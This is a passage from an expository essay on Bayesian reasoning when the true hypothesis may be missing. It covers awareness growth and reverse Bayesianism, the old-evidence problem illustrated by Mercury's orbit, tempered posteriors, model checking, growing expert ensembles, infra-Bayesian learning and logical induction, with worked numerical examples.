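The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite probability. In their *open-minded Bayesianism*, a reasoner either gives it an indefinite probability, written as a symbol with no number attached, or gives it no probability at all. De Canson explains that the reasoner can still compare the named hypotheses with one another in either case. The doctor arrived at her last column this way. She can say that influenza is one and a half times as probable as malaria and about three times as probable as typhoid without deciding how probable "something else" is.

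The drawback is that the doctor often needs the absolute probability. Suppose a drug for influenza is worth giving only if the patient is more likely than not to have influenza. If the named illnesses were the only possible ones, the probability of influenza would be 51 percent and the drug would be worth giving. Because the patient may have an illness she has not thought of, the real probability of influenza could be anything between 20 and 51 percent, and she can't decide about the drug without judging roughly how likely such an illness is.

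An ordinary Bayesian with the true hypothesis on her list will, under standard conditions, eventually become almost certain of it. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that open-minded Bayesianism does not preserve this guarantee. Suppose a coin is fair and "the coin is fair" is on the list. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 20 results, and specifies the next few. If we decide that this hypothesis should have had a prior of 0.001, it is now about 1,000 times as probable as the fair coin, because it gives the results a probability of 1 and the fair coin gives them a probability of about one in a million. The next few tosses will probably refute it. But someone can then propose another hypothesis that fits the longer record, and this could go on forever even though the true hypothesis was on the list from the start.

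Sterkenburg and de Heide offered a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee. A new hypothesis gets credit only for evidence that arrives after someone proposes it, so fitting it to earlier evidence gives it no advantage. The drawback is that typhoid would get no credit for the fever that made the doctor think of it, unless she used her judgment to include that credit in its starting probability.

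We could instead be stricter about the retrospective prior. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 tosses, and before the first toss nobody had any reason to single out the one that came up. If we give all hypotheses of this kind a total prior of 0.001, this one gets about a billionth, and its perfect fit only raises its probability back to 0.001. Typhoid is different because doctors knew about it before this patient fell ill. A retrospective prior is safe only if the person setting it is honest about how many other hypotheses she would have proposed just as readily if the evidence had been different.

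### Keeping the old ratios

When the doctor had considered only influenza and malaria, the fever left them with odds of 3 to 2. After she thought of typhoid, the odds between those two were still 3 to 2. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that awareness growth should always work like this. They called their rule *reverse Bayesianism*. In ordinary updating, a reasoner removes possibilities and the survivors keep their ratios. Here she adds possibilities, and the old ones again keep their ratios. If P is her credence before the growth and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then for any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B

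P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Steele and Stefánsson apply this rule only to "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without such a restriction, the ratio between "influenza" and "not influenza" would also have to stay the same, and no existing hypothesis could ever lose credence to a new one.

The rule determines how to reduce the probabilities of the old hypotheses, often in the obvious way, but not how much probability to give the new one. The naturalist who sorted birds into species followed the rule without trying. If her tenth bird belongs to a new species, the eleventh has a probability of 6/11 of belonging to the first species and 3/11 of belonging to the second, so the odds between those two are still 2 to 1.

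Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails as a general requirement. In one of their examples, nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. The relative credibility of those views changed once physicists had learned of special relativity and accepted it. The example is imperfect, since accepting a theory takes more than becoming aware of it.

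In their better, more domestic example, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had told you she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had not thought of that, and now an affair seems much less probable relative to their just being good friends.

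Some invented numbers show why the ratio changes. Suppose that before that evening you gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and an innocent friendship 0.95. You thought what you saw had a probability of 0.2 if they were having an affair, but only 0.001 if they were just friends, because you could think of no innocent reason for the lie. The odds on an affair are then about 10 to 1. The party is an innocent reason, and if the chance that two such friends would be secretly planning one that evening is 0.02, the probability of what you saw rises to 0.021 under friendship. The odds on an affair fall to about 1 to 2.

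Typhoid was a rival to influenza and malaria, and thinking of it didn't change what either of them predicted. The party is one way the two could be just friends, so thinking of it changed how well that hypothesis explained what you saw. Reverse Bayesianism is reasonable in the first kind of case but not in the second. Steele and Stefánsson similarly allow that the rule may hold where its defenders apply it, for instance to scientific theories that exclude one another. They suggest that it holds when the new idea isn't evidence for one old idea over another.

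A defender of the rule could reply that the change has two stages. First you become aware of the party, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then you learn something, which alters it. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply artificial, because the second stage would be a spontaneous change of mind with nothing to explain it. In the party example, though, you change your mind because you recalculate a likelihood that you had got wrong by overlooking something. The reply technically preserves the rule, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what to believe afterwards, since the change in the ratio comes entirely from the recalculation, which is not an update on new evidence.

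The same thing can happen when someone refines a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or hard. You expect it to be easy because the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. A critic might say that you should have worked this out earlier from what you knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but had not yet thought of the distinction between easy and hard language.

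Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, under which your old credences should still hold if you *suppose* that the old possibilities were the only ones. This works in the party example, where the odds on an affair are still 10 to 1 if you set the party aside. It fails in the cinema example. Every film has either easy or hard language, so supposing that one of the old possibilities is true rules nothing out, and the rule would wrongly require your old credences to stay unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth can change how a person understands any of the old propositions, so no general rule separates the credences it affects from those it doesn't. Aronowitz finds that Steele and Stefánsson's own account fits the pears case well but allows so many kinds of change that it is hard to see what could refute it.

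In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew retells a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You give a credence of 1/2 to the singer being Bob and 1/2 to the singer being the landlord. You know that Bob is a tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If all the old ratios stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves no credence for the other tenant.

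We can avoid this result by applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities on the old list, the landlord and Bob. Pettigrew considers that version closer to what Karni and Vierø proposed, but he has a different example against it. All you know about your friend Jan's politics is that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, so you give each a credence of 1/3. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew argues that you might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known about all four from the start. This raises your credence that Jan is a liberal to 1/2, which is twice your credence that she is a conservative, although the two were equal before.

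This case is less convincing than the shower. By the same reasoning, someone who learned to distinguish ten kinds of liberal would become 83 percent confident that Jan was a liberal. Pettigrew replies that the usual hierarchy of political labels is not evidence of how many people hold each position, so there was no better reason to divide credence equally among the three broad labels. That is fair, but it suggests that you should have had little confidence in the original thirds, not that the new quarters are well supported.

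### What the arguments for updating support

Philosophers have several arguments that a rational person must update by Bayes' rule after getting new evidence. Pettigrew asked what six of these arguments would support if the person thought of a new hypothesis instead. The six form three pairs, each with one argument about making good decisions and one about having accurate beliefs.

The arguments of Peter Brown and of Hilary Greaves and David Wallace compare plans for responding to each thing you might learn. Before the evidence arrives, you expect the plan to follow Bayes' rule to have the best results. With awareness growth, you can't calculate a plan's expected results, because you would need probabilities for the ways your awareness might grow, and to have those you would already have to be aware of the new possibilities. These arguments therefore place no limits on what you may believe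 after your awareness grows, a result that Pettigrew calls *Anything Goes*.

David Lewis argued, and R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew argued in a counterpart about accuracy, that your present credences should be a weighted average of those your plan might lead you to adopt. If they aren't, a bookmaker can offer you bets, some now and some later, that you will accept and that together are certain to lose you money. This requirement also applies to awareness growth, but it is very weak. Suppose you give 1/2 to Jan's being on the left. You plan to lower this to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. There is no reason for either change, but they average to 1/2, so the plan meets the requirement. And if we look only at the change someone actually made, we can always invent an opposite change that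 would have balanced it.

The last pair does not use plans. Dmitri Gallow argues that when you learn something, you stop caring how accurate your beliefs would be in situations you can now rule out. Judged by your old credences, the best new ones are then those given by Bayes' rule. If your awareness grows by refinement and you learn nothing else, you can rule out nothing new, so by the same standard you should keep your old credences. Pettigrew calls this *Conservatism*, and it would forbid the move from thirds to quarters. If your awareness grows by expansion, the argument gives no guidance, because your old credences do not cover all the possibilities you now recognize.

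So arguments that support the same response to new evidence can support different responses to new awareness, and Pettigrew does not think that any of them settles the matter. Even the arguments for Conservatism assume that you are still bound by your old credences. On his view, you are bound by them only as long as you go on seeing the world through them. A new idea may lead you to ask what you would have believed if you had thought of it at the start, and if the answer differs from what you believe now, you are free to start again from that answer. The doctor did this when she asked what prior typhoid should have had. Usually only a few beliefs are affected. Realizing that Jan might be a leftist gives you reason to rethink your beliefs about her politics, but not your estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

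An expansion can even give you a practical reason to change your credences. Suppose you have a credence of 1/3 in each of three possibilities: that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You will then pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each position, that pay £3 if she holds it. If those are the only possibilities, you will break even. Once you realize that she might be a leftist, you can see that you might lose all £3 and cannot make a profit.

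Pettigrew's view seems to permit people to change their minds for no reason, and he answers the objection that this is irrational. Suppose you think rain has a probability of 0.4 and later, having learned nothing, you change to 0.6. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, your two beliefs have a total inaccuracy of 0.52 whether or not it rains. Holding 0.5 both times would have given you 0.50, so you were certain to do worse than you could have. Pettigrew replies that by the time you reconsider, you can no longer choose what you believed earlier. You can only keep 0.4 or change it, and neither is certain to be better. This answers the objection, but it also means that the theory gives individuals a lot of freedom in choosing their credences. Some Bayesians avoid this freedom by holding that a body of evidence always permits exactly one set of credences. They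 need no rule for awareness growth, but they do need a method for working out the right credences afresh each time.

### Is every new idea a finer distinction?

De Canson thinks that philosophers have given up on ordinary Bayesianism too quickly, and that there is nothing wrong with the catch-all. Critics usually object that we can't give it a probability because we don't know what is in it. De Canson answers with the example of someone who has received a wrapped book and has so far thought only of novels and poetry. If she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is probably neither, even if she can't name any other kind. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have turned out to be false has a similar reason to expect that the true one is not yet on the list. Many hypotheses with names are also just as hard to judge as the catch-all.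 Most people don't know what supersymmetry predicts, just as they don't know what an undiscovered theory would predict.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt whether a catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to believe it, since she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to understand "all the others". De Canson replies that ordinary probability theory already requires people to be able to understand a catch-all, because anyone who can entertain "it is a novel or a book of poems" must be able to entertain its negation, which is the catch-all. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement. When the owner of the book first hears of short stories, she learns to tell apart things she had lumped together, just as she would if she learned to tell prose poems from verse.

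Suppose the doctor had estimated, before thinking of typhoid, that an unnamed illness would produce such a fever with a probability of 0.36. After seeing the fever, she would have assigned 0.349 to influenza, 0.233 to malaria and 0.419 to something else. When she thinks of typhoid, she can split the 0.419 into 0.105 for typhoid and 0.314 for illnesses she still hasn't thought of, without changing the other two probabilities. She now has absolute probabilities, which open-minded Bayesianism could not give her.

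But suppose her estimate had been 0.05. The catch-all would then have contributed 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.010, to the total probability of the fever. Typhoid alone contributes 0.018, which is more than the whole catch-all, so her estimate was too low. When she corrects it, influenza falls from 0.55 to at most 0.51, although she has no new evidence about the patient. De Canson's view describes how her possibilities fit together before and after the new idea. It doesn't cover what she should do when she discovers that her old numbers were mistaken, and de Canson treats the rules for changing credences as a separate question.

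De Canson also considers someone who is sure that every book is either a novel or poetry, so her list excludes anything else. This person has mistaken a contingent fact for a necessary one. De Canson regards this as part of the familiar problem that Bayesians assume logical omniscience, not as a new problem about awareness.

### What Einstein learned from Mercury

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers later put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In November 1915, Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the excess. Physicists have regarded this as strong support for the theory ever since.

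In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians have trouble explaining why Mercury's orbit was evidence for general relativity in 1915. Everyone in the field was already certain of the orbit, so this evidence, E, had a probability of 1. If P(E) is 1, then P(H | E) equals P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E can't raise the probability of anything. This is the *problem of old evidence*. According to Aronowitz, Glymour paired it with the problem of new theories. He expected Bayesians to answer that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", and he thought this conflicted with the aim of explaining how even ideal scientists argue.

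One common reply is to imagine that we did not know the evidence. We ask how probable general relativity would have seemed to someone who had never heard about Mercury's orbit, and how much learning about it would have raised that probability. The doctor did this with typhoid. She could set one fever aside fairly easily, but it is much harder to say what Einstein would have believed without Mercury. He had hoped since 1907 that a new theory of gravity would explain its orbit, and without knowing about the anomaly, he might have built a different theory. We can use this approach to judge how strongly Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, but not to explain what changed in Einstein's mind in November 1915, because he had known about the orbit for years.

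Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that in such cases scientists learn that the theory *entails* the old evidence. His reply therefore gives up the assumption of logical omniscience. Suppose that before doing the calculation Einstein gave his new theory a probability of 0.3, and thought it would yield the right figure with a probability of 0.9 if it was true and 0.05 if it was false. When the calculation came out at 43 arcseconds, his credence should have risen to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.035), or about 0.89.

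Garber's reply explains November 1915 quite well, but it does less for a student who learns the theory and the calculation in the same lecture. She never had a credence in the theory without knowing about Mercury, but Mercury is still a good reason for her to believe it. For her, the imagined prior seems the better answer. So Garber's reply is about how someone's confidence changed on a certain day, while the imagined prior is about how well the evidence supports the theory. Garber's reply also needs the theory to be on the list of hypotheses, with a probability, before anyone does the calculation, and neither reply explains how general relativity got on the list.

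On Mercury, then, the advocate of separation on LessWrong was right that Einstein had no data that other physicists lacked. In 1915 Einstein thought of a hypothesis that the old data could support, then worked out the likelihood, which showed how strongly they supported it.

Aronowitz thinks the question underlying the others is whether finding the hypothesis was also a kind of learning. She reads Glymour as holding that a theory is more than a list of its consequences. For a Bayesian, general relativity and a complete table of everything it predicts are the same hypothesis, but only the theory explains anything. If theories fit the evidence in some way beyond predicting it, a scientist might be able to work from the evidence toward a new theory instead of waiting for one to occur to her. Aronowitz thinks no one has fully solved this problem. The proposals she surveys assume that the thinker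 already knows a good deal, such as what theories in a field generally look like.

Einstein's route to the theory fits this picture in part, because a failed test of an earlier version helped send him looking for it. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's orbit from the earlier equations and got only 18 arcseconds. In November 1915 he told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that this failure was one of his reasons for abandoning that version.

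## Methods that do not assume the truth is among the hypotheses

Einstein counted his earlier equations' failure to explain Mercury's orbit as a reason to give them up, and it would have been a reason even if he had had no better theory. Bayes' rule has no step for rejecting a theory without an alternative, because it can only move probability from one listed hypothesis to another.

The defender of traditional research on LessWrong concluded that someone who knows her hypothesis space is incomplete should not try to approximate Bayesian updating over it. That advice is useful only if some other procedure does better. Statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several procedures that weaken or drop the realizability assumption, and most keep much of Bayes' rule.

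### Giving the evidence less weight

The usual justification for a posterior assumes that the likelihoods are right. Jewson reviews another that does not. Suppose we have to choose new probabilities q(h) for our hypotheses after seeing evidence E, and we want them to fit the evidence without straying far from the prior. We can measure the misfit by the average log loss of the hypotheses, and the straying by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior. The total to minimize is

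Σ q(h) log[1/P(E | h)] + Σ q(h) log[q(h)/P(h)]

The two sums combine into Σ q(h) log[q(h) / (P(h) P(E | h))]. By Bayes' rule, P(h) P(E | h) equals P(h | E) P(E), so the total is the divergence of q from the ordinary posterior, plus log[1/P(E)]. The second term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is zero if q is the ordinary posterior and positive otherwise, so the ordinary posterior minimizes the total. The derivation doesn't assume that any of the hypotheses is true.

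It did give fit and closeness to the prior equal weight. If we multiply the misfit by a number w, the same steps lead to probabilities proportional to

P(h) × P(E | h)^w

Statisticians call this a *tempered posterior* and the approach *generalized Bayes*. Setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, setting it to 0 ignores the evidence, and values in between slow the updating. Grünwald and van Ommen fixed their regression by using a value between 0 and 1.

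Consider again the fair coin whose only listed biases are 1/3 and 2/3. If it lands heads 5,050 times in 10,000, the excess of 100 heads puts the 2/3 coin ahead by 100 bits. Tempering reduces this to 100w bits:

| Power (w) | Odds on the 2/3 coin | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^30 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.666 |
| 0.01 | 2 to 1 | 0.556 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |

After 100 flips, a power of 0.1 would have been low enough, because tempering cuts the typical lead from 10 bits to one. After 10,000 flips, it makes almost no difference to the forecast. Any fixed power above zero only delays the problem here, because the lead keeps growing.

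Tempering works better for the statistician who assumed that her measurements had a standard deviation of 1 when it was really 3. Her interval was three times too narrow, and a power of 1/9 widens it enough to contain the true average 95 percent of the time. But if she also estimates a second average, from measurements whose standard deviation she assumed was 1 when it was really 1/2, that average needs a power of 4. Jewson notes that a single power can't in general give every parameter the right uncertainty.

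She also has to find the right power without knowing the truth. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests four ways of choosing it from the data. One of them, Grünwald's SafeBayes, goes through the observations in order for each candidate power, adding up the average log loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior. It then picks the power with the lowest total. It scores single hypotheses because in the regression problem the average of many curves forecast well even though the individual curves were bad. SafeBayes can't guide the choice for our two coins, because each coin has an average log loss of 1.085 bits per toss whatever the power.

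Another method, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data many times and adjusts the power until 95 percent intervals contain the best-fitting value in about 95 percent of the resamples. Wu and Martin found that this method tended to come closest to the stated coverage. But in some of their examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods to overcome.

We can also change how we measure misfit. The person who modeled lottery payouts with a sharply peaked symmetric curve was in effect minimizing the absolute error, which led her to the median payout of zero. If she replaces the log loss with squared error, the best value is the average payout, which is what she wanted to know. But her uncertainty then depends on the units. Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change the best value but makes the posterior much narrower, so she also has to calibrate the scale of the loss.

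These methods help when the list of hypotheses includes one that is good enough for the purpose. A better power or loss can help identify the most useful hypothesis on the list, with a spread that better reflects the uncertainty around it, but it can't add a new hypothesis.

### Comparing the model with the data

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend Bayesian methods but reject the idea that science consists of tracking how posterior probabilities change. They argue that every model now used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. They recommend that the analyst fit a model by Bayes' rule, simulate data from it, and compare the simulations with the real data. If they differ in a way that matters for her purpose, she changes the model and starts again.

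Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, but the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it is fair and that it lands heads one time in four. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, she becomes almost certain that the coin is fair. But if she repeatedly simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin, she will get 75 or more heads in only about one simulation in 3.5 million. She can therefore see that something is wrong before she has another hypothesis.

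Whether her check finds a problem depends on which feature of the data she compares. In the betting game, where the opponent made heads and tails alternate, 100 tosses include 50 heads, the average for a fair coin. The number of times the result changes from one toss to the next reveals the problem, because it is 99, the maximum, and a fair coin averages 49.5. Passing a check shows only that the model reproduces the features compared.

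Gelman and Shalizi's example concerns income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his coauthors began with a model in which some states leaned more Republican than others, but a rise in income had the same effect on voters everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so the researchers let the effect of income vary by state. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, found that this model failed too, and expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true, but used Bayesian inference to fit models detailed enough for their failures to be informative.

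They call the difficulty a "Bayesian principal-agent problem", after the economist's problem of getting an employee to serve an employer's interests. The agent is an idealized reasoner, or a piece of software, that has a fixed hypothesis space and learns only by conditioning. It assigns probability 1 to the claim that some hypothesis in the space is exactly true. The scientist who uses it isn't certain of this, so she can't rely on the agent to discover that the whole space is inadequate. In a 2024 blog post, *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics...*, Gelman says an advantage of Bayesian inference is that a bad model can give ridiculous answers, since an obvious failure prompts someone to fix the model.

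Model checking has no general guarantee comparable to the log-loss bound. An analyst who revises a model after checking it is also in the same position as Alice, who chose her hypothesis after seeing the results. The revised model will fit the feature of the data that prompted the revision, so this fit is weak evidence for the model. When one income group in New York seemed oddly favorable to John McCain, Gelman and Shalizi proposed looking at other surveys.

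Some Bayesians accept model checking but dispute the philosophy behind it. The psychologist John Kruschke objects to calling the check non-Bayesian. He thinks a low probability under one model is inconclusive by itself, and that the analyst should then expand the model and estimate the expanded version by Bayes' rule. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also agree that checking matters, but want to keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method of inference.

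Kruschke's procedure works well on the coin. If the reasoner responds to the 75 heads by adding a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally probable, that result is about 52,000 times as probable under the new hypothesis as under the fair coin. Bayes' rule can therefore assess the new hypothesis. But she added it because the simulations looked nothing like the data, and applying Bayes' rule to the two original coins would not have led her to do so. She could have avoided that step only by including the coin of unknown bias from the start, and then the same question would arise about whatever the larger space omits. Gelman and Shalizi seem to be right on this point, and the example illustrates the separation claim fairly clearly.

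### Forecasters who arrive late

The log-loss guarantee is a result in *prediction with expert advice*, a field in which the experts may be hypotheses, people or programs. A learner's *regret* relative to an expert is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. Similar bounds on regret hold for some other measures of error, including squared error when the possible values lie in a fixed range.

In the standard theory, the learner has all its experts from the start. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) allows new ones to join in any round, without the learner knowing in advance how many there will be. A new expert has no record, so the learner has to decide how much weight to give it. The paper's algorithm, GrowingHedge, treats the new expert as if it had made the learner's own forecasts in every earlier round, so those rounds count neither for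 nor against it. Under log loss, its share of the total weight on entry is its initial weight divided by the sum of the initial weights of all experts present.

Suppose someone proposes the three-quarter coin after 100 tosses, 75 of them heads. If it has the same initial weight as the fair coin and the quarter coin, it starts with a 1/3 share of the total weight. On later tosses, the learner's total loss exceeds the three-quarter coin's by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, if no other hypotheses are added. But the learner can't recover its loss from the first 100 tosses, which was about 101 bits, while the right hypothesis would have lost 81. Those 20 bits are most of the extra loss from adding the three-quarter coin late, and the extra loss would have been larger if nobody had thought of it until the thousandth toss.

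The bound on the learner's extra loss relative to an expert grows slowly with the number of experts. With equal initial weights and one new expert per round, the bound after a million rounds is about 20 bits for every expert. Mourtada and Maillard also consider initial weights inversely proportional to the round of entry. For an expert that joined in round 1,000, the bound after a million rounds is then 14 bits.

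GrowingHedge has the same advantages and drawbacks as Sterkenburg and de Heide's forward-looking rule, which also gives a new hypothesis no credit for earlier evidence.

Mourtada and Maillard do not say where new models should come from. In *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, Shalizi, Jacobs and colleagues (2011) divide a time series into periods of equal length and add a new model at the start of each, fitted at first only to the period just ended. The oldest model learns from the whole series and the newest only from recent data, so the pool can cope with a sudden change without anyone having to detect it.

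Shalizi and colleagues tried this on the quarterly growth of the American economy from 1947 to 2010, adding a model every four years. Each model was a simple formula that predicts growth from the previous 12 quarters, and statistical tests firmly rejected all of them as descriptions of the data. The pool's accumulated loss still stayed close to that of a more elaborate standard method that used hindsight to estimate the trend. This is a modest form of hypothesis generation, because the new models have new coefficients but all share a form that the researchers chose at the start. They also point out that low regret is not very reassuring when none of the experts predicts well.

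### Hypotheses about part of the world

A robot may know well how dishes fall but have only a vague idea of what people in the kitchen will do. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for both. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis can leave the people's behavior unspecified. For each action, it gives a set of probability distributions. Any distribution in the set may apply, and which one applies can change from round to round in response to what the agent does. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

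In the betting game, where a correct pick wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1, one such hypothesis might be that whichever side the bettor picks has at least a 40 percent chance of coming up. In the worst case, a bet then gains 20 cents on average, so betting is worthwhile. Another hypothesis might be that anything can happen. In the worst case, a bet then loses $1, so quitting is better. If an opponent controls the coin, only the second hypothesis is true, even though it doesn't describe the opponent.

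This is a weaker form of realizability, in which some hypothesis in the space must still be true but only has to be a true constraint on the world. Including the hypothesis "anything can happen" always meets this requirement, but the resulting guarantee is no better than what the agent could secure in the worst possible world.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and the amount that the best action would guarantee under a true hypothesis. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the most favorable one guarantees. For two families of problems, they prove that regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round roughly halves each time T quadruples.

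The algorithm combines hypotheses in a way that resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep profiting forever, so the forecasts can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis. One more bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This bettor is needed because a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still mislead the agent. For example, if a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the real reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 would be too high but would never conflict with the hypothesis.

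Appel and Kosoy's algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents a special case in which a learner can achieve regret of order √T in reasonable computing time. In this case the reward is a linear function of the action and the outcome, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome.

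A simpler version of their learner, with regret of order T^(2/3), shows the idea. It keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible for each action. The region starts very small, and the learner chooses the action whose worst outcome within it is best. It repeats that action for a block of rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The learner is optimistic because it guards only against what its observations so far suggest is possible. Each average worse than the region allowed for makes it more cautious, and this can happen only a limited number of times. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the environment could produce but never does.

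Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method. So even a learner that needs only partial hypotheses may require more computation than it has available.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, report the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for very simple problems. In their main test the agent repeatedly chose between two options, one paying 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3. In "risky" worlds the better-paying option also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worst. The table gives the median regret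 for it and for a Bayesian agent that always took the option with the highest expected reward:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Caution improved results when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but worsened them when the world was probably safe. The paper's title is therefore accurate only for the worst case, as stated. The experiment does not test a missing hypothesis, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses included the risky world, with a low prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, rather than at the theoretical √T rate.

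### Beliefs that change without an observation

Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a market partly from work on logical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues wanted a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. They imagined a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and treated the share's price as the statement's probability.

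The traders are computer programs that decide quickly what to buy and sell. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose that no quick method predicts the distant digits of pi, and that each digit is a 7 about one time in ten. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for distant digits, a trader could keep selling those shares and profit without limit. Prices for distant digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, until someone calculates those digits.

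A trader doesn't need a theory of all of mathematics. One trader might buy shares in a statement and in its negation whenever the two together cost less than $1, and do nothing else. Each trader exploits one kind of mistake, so the market can learn from them even if none has a complete hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices and that they converge to a consistent set of probabilities, though they may be inconsistent at any finite time.

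Putnam's argument still applies. No computable market could correctly price a series of statements that are each true exactly if their own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. A logical inductor's prices for these statements on those days approach 50 cents, which leaves no trader a mistake large enough to exploit. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It admits new traders day by day, but only from a list of all possible traders that its designers fixed beforehand.

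The prices can change overnight even if nobody has observed anything new, because the traders have had more time to calculate. Strict Bayesians allow beliefs to change only when the reasoner becomes certain of new evidence.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had rejected that restriction long before. In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, without becoming certain of any statement about her experience. Suppose her credence in green rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and she thinks the cloth has a 0.4 probability of selling if it is green and 0.8 if it is not. *Jeffrey's rule* keeps those two probabilities and weights them by her new credences, so her credence that the cloth will sell falls from 0.68 to 0.52. The rule does not determine how confident the glimpse should have made her that the cloth is green.

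Jeffrey called his view *radical probabilism*, and Demski adopted the name in a 2020 essay on LessWrong. Demski treats logical inductors as an example of how a reasoner can be rational without conditioning on anything. On this view, we should judge changes of belief by whether someone could predict and exploit them, not by whether they all follow one formula. If a reasoner can foresee that her credence in rain will be higher tomorrow, she should raise it today. This standard allows changes of mind that come from a new idea, but it does little to determine how large any particular change should be.

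In a discussion of the essay, Demski considered how a reasoner might represent the thought "I don't have a good hypothesis". This thought makes no predictions, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to it directly. Demski suggested treating it as a special hypothesis, which he called "Socratic", whose probabilities need not add up to 1. For example, it might give each of infinitely many possible numbers the same small value ε.

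Suppose a model of a bathroom scale predicts normally distributed readings with a mean of 70 kg and a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The Socratic hypothesis, that none of the available hypotheses is good, has a prior of about 1/1,000 and a constant density of 0.1 per kilogram. If the model is right, its density at a typical reading is about 0.48, so each weighing reduces the odds on the Socratic hypothesis roughly fivefold. At a reading of 72 kg, the model's density is only 0.00027. One such reading multiplies the prior odds on the Socratic hypothesis by about 370, and two multiply them by about 140,000, to about 140 to 1.

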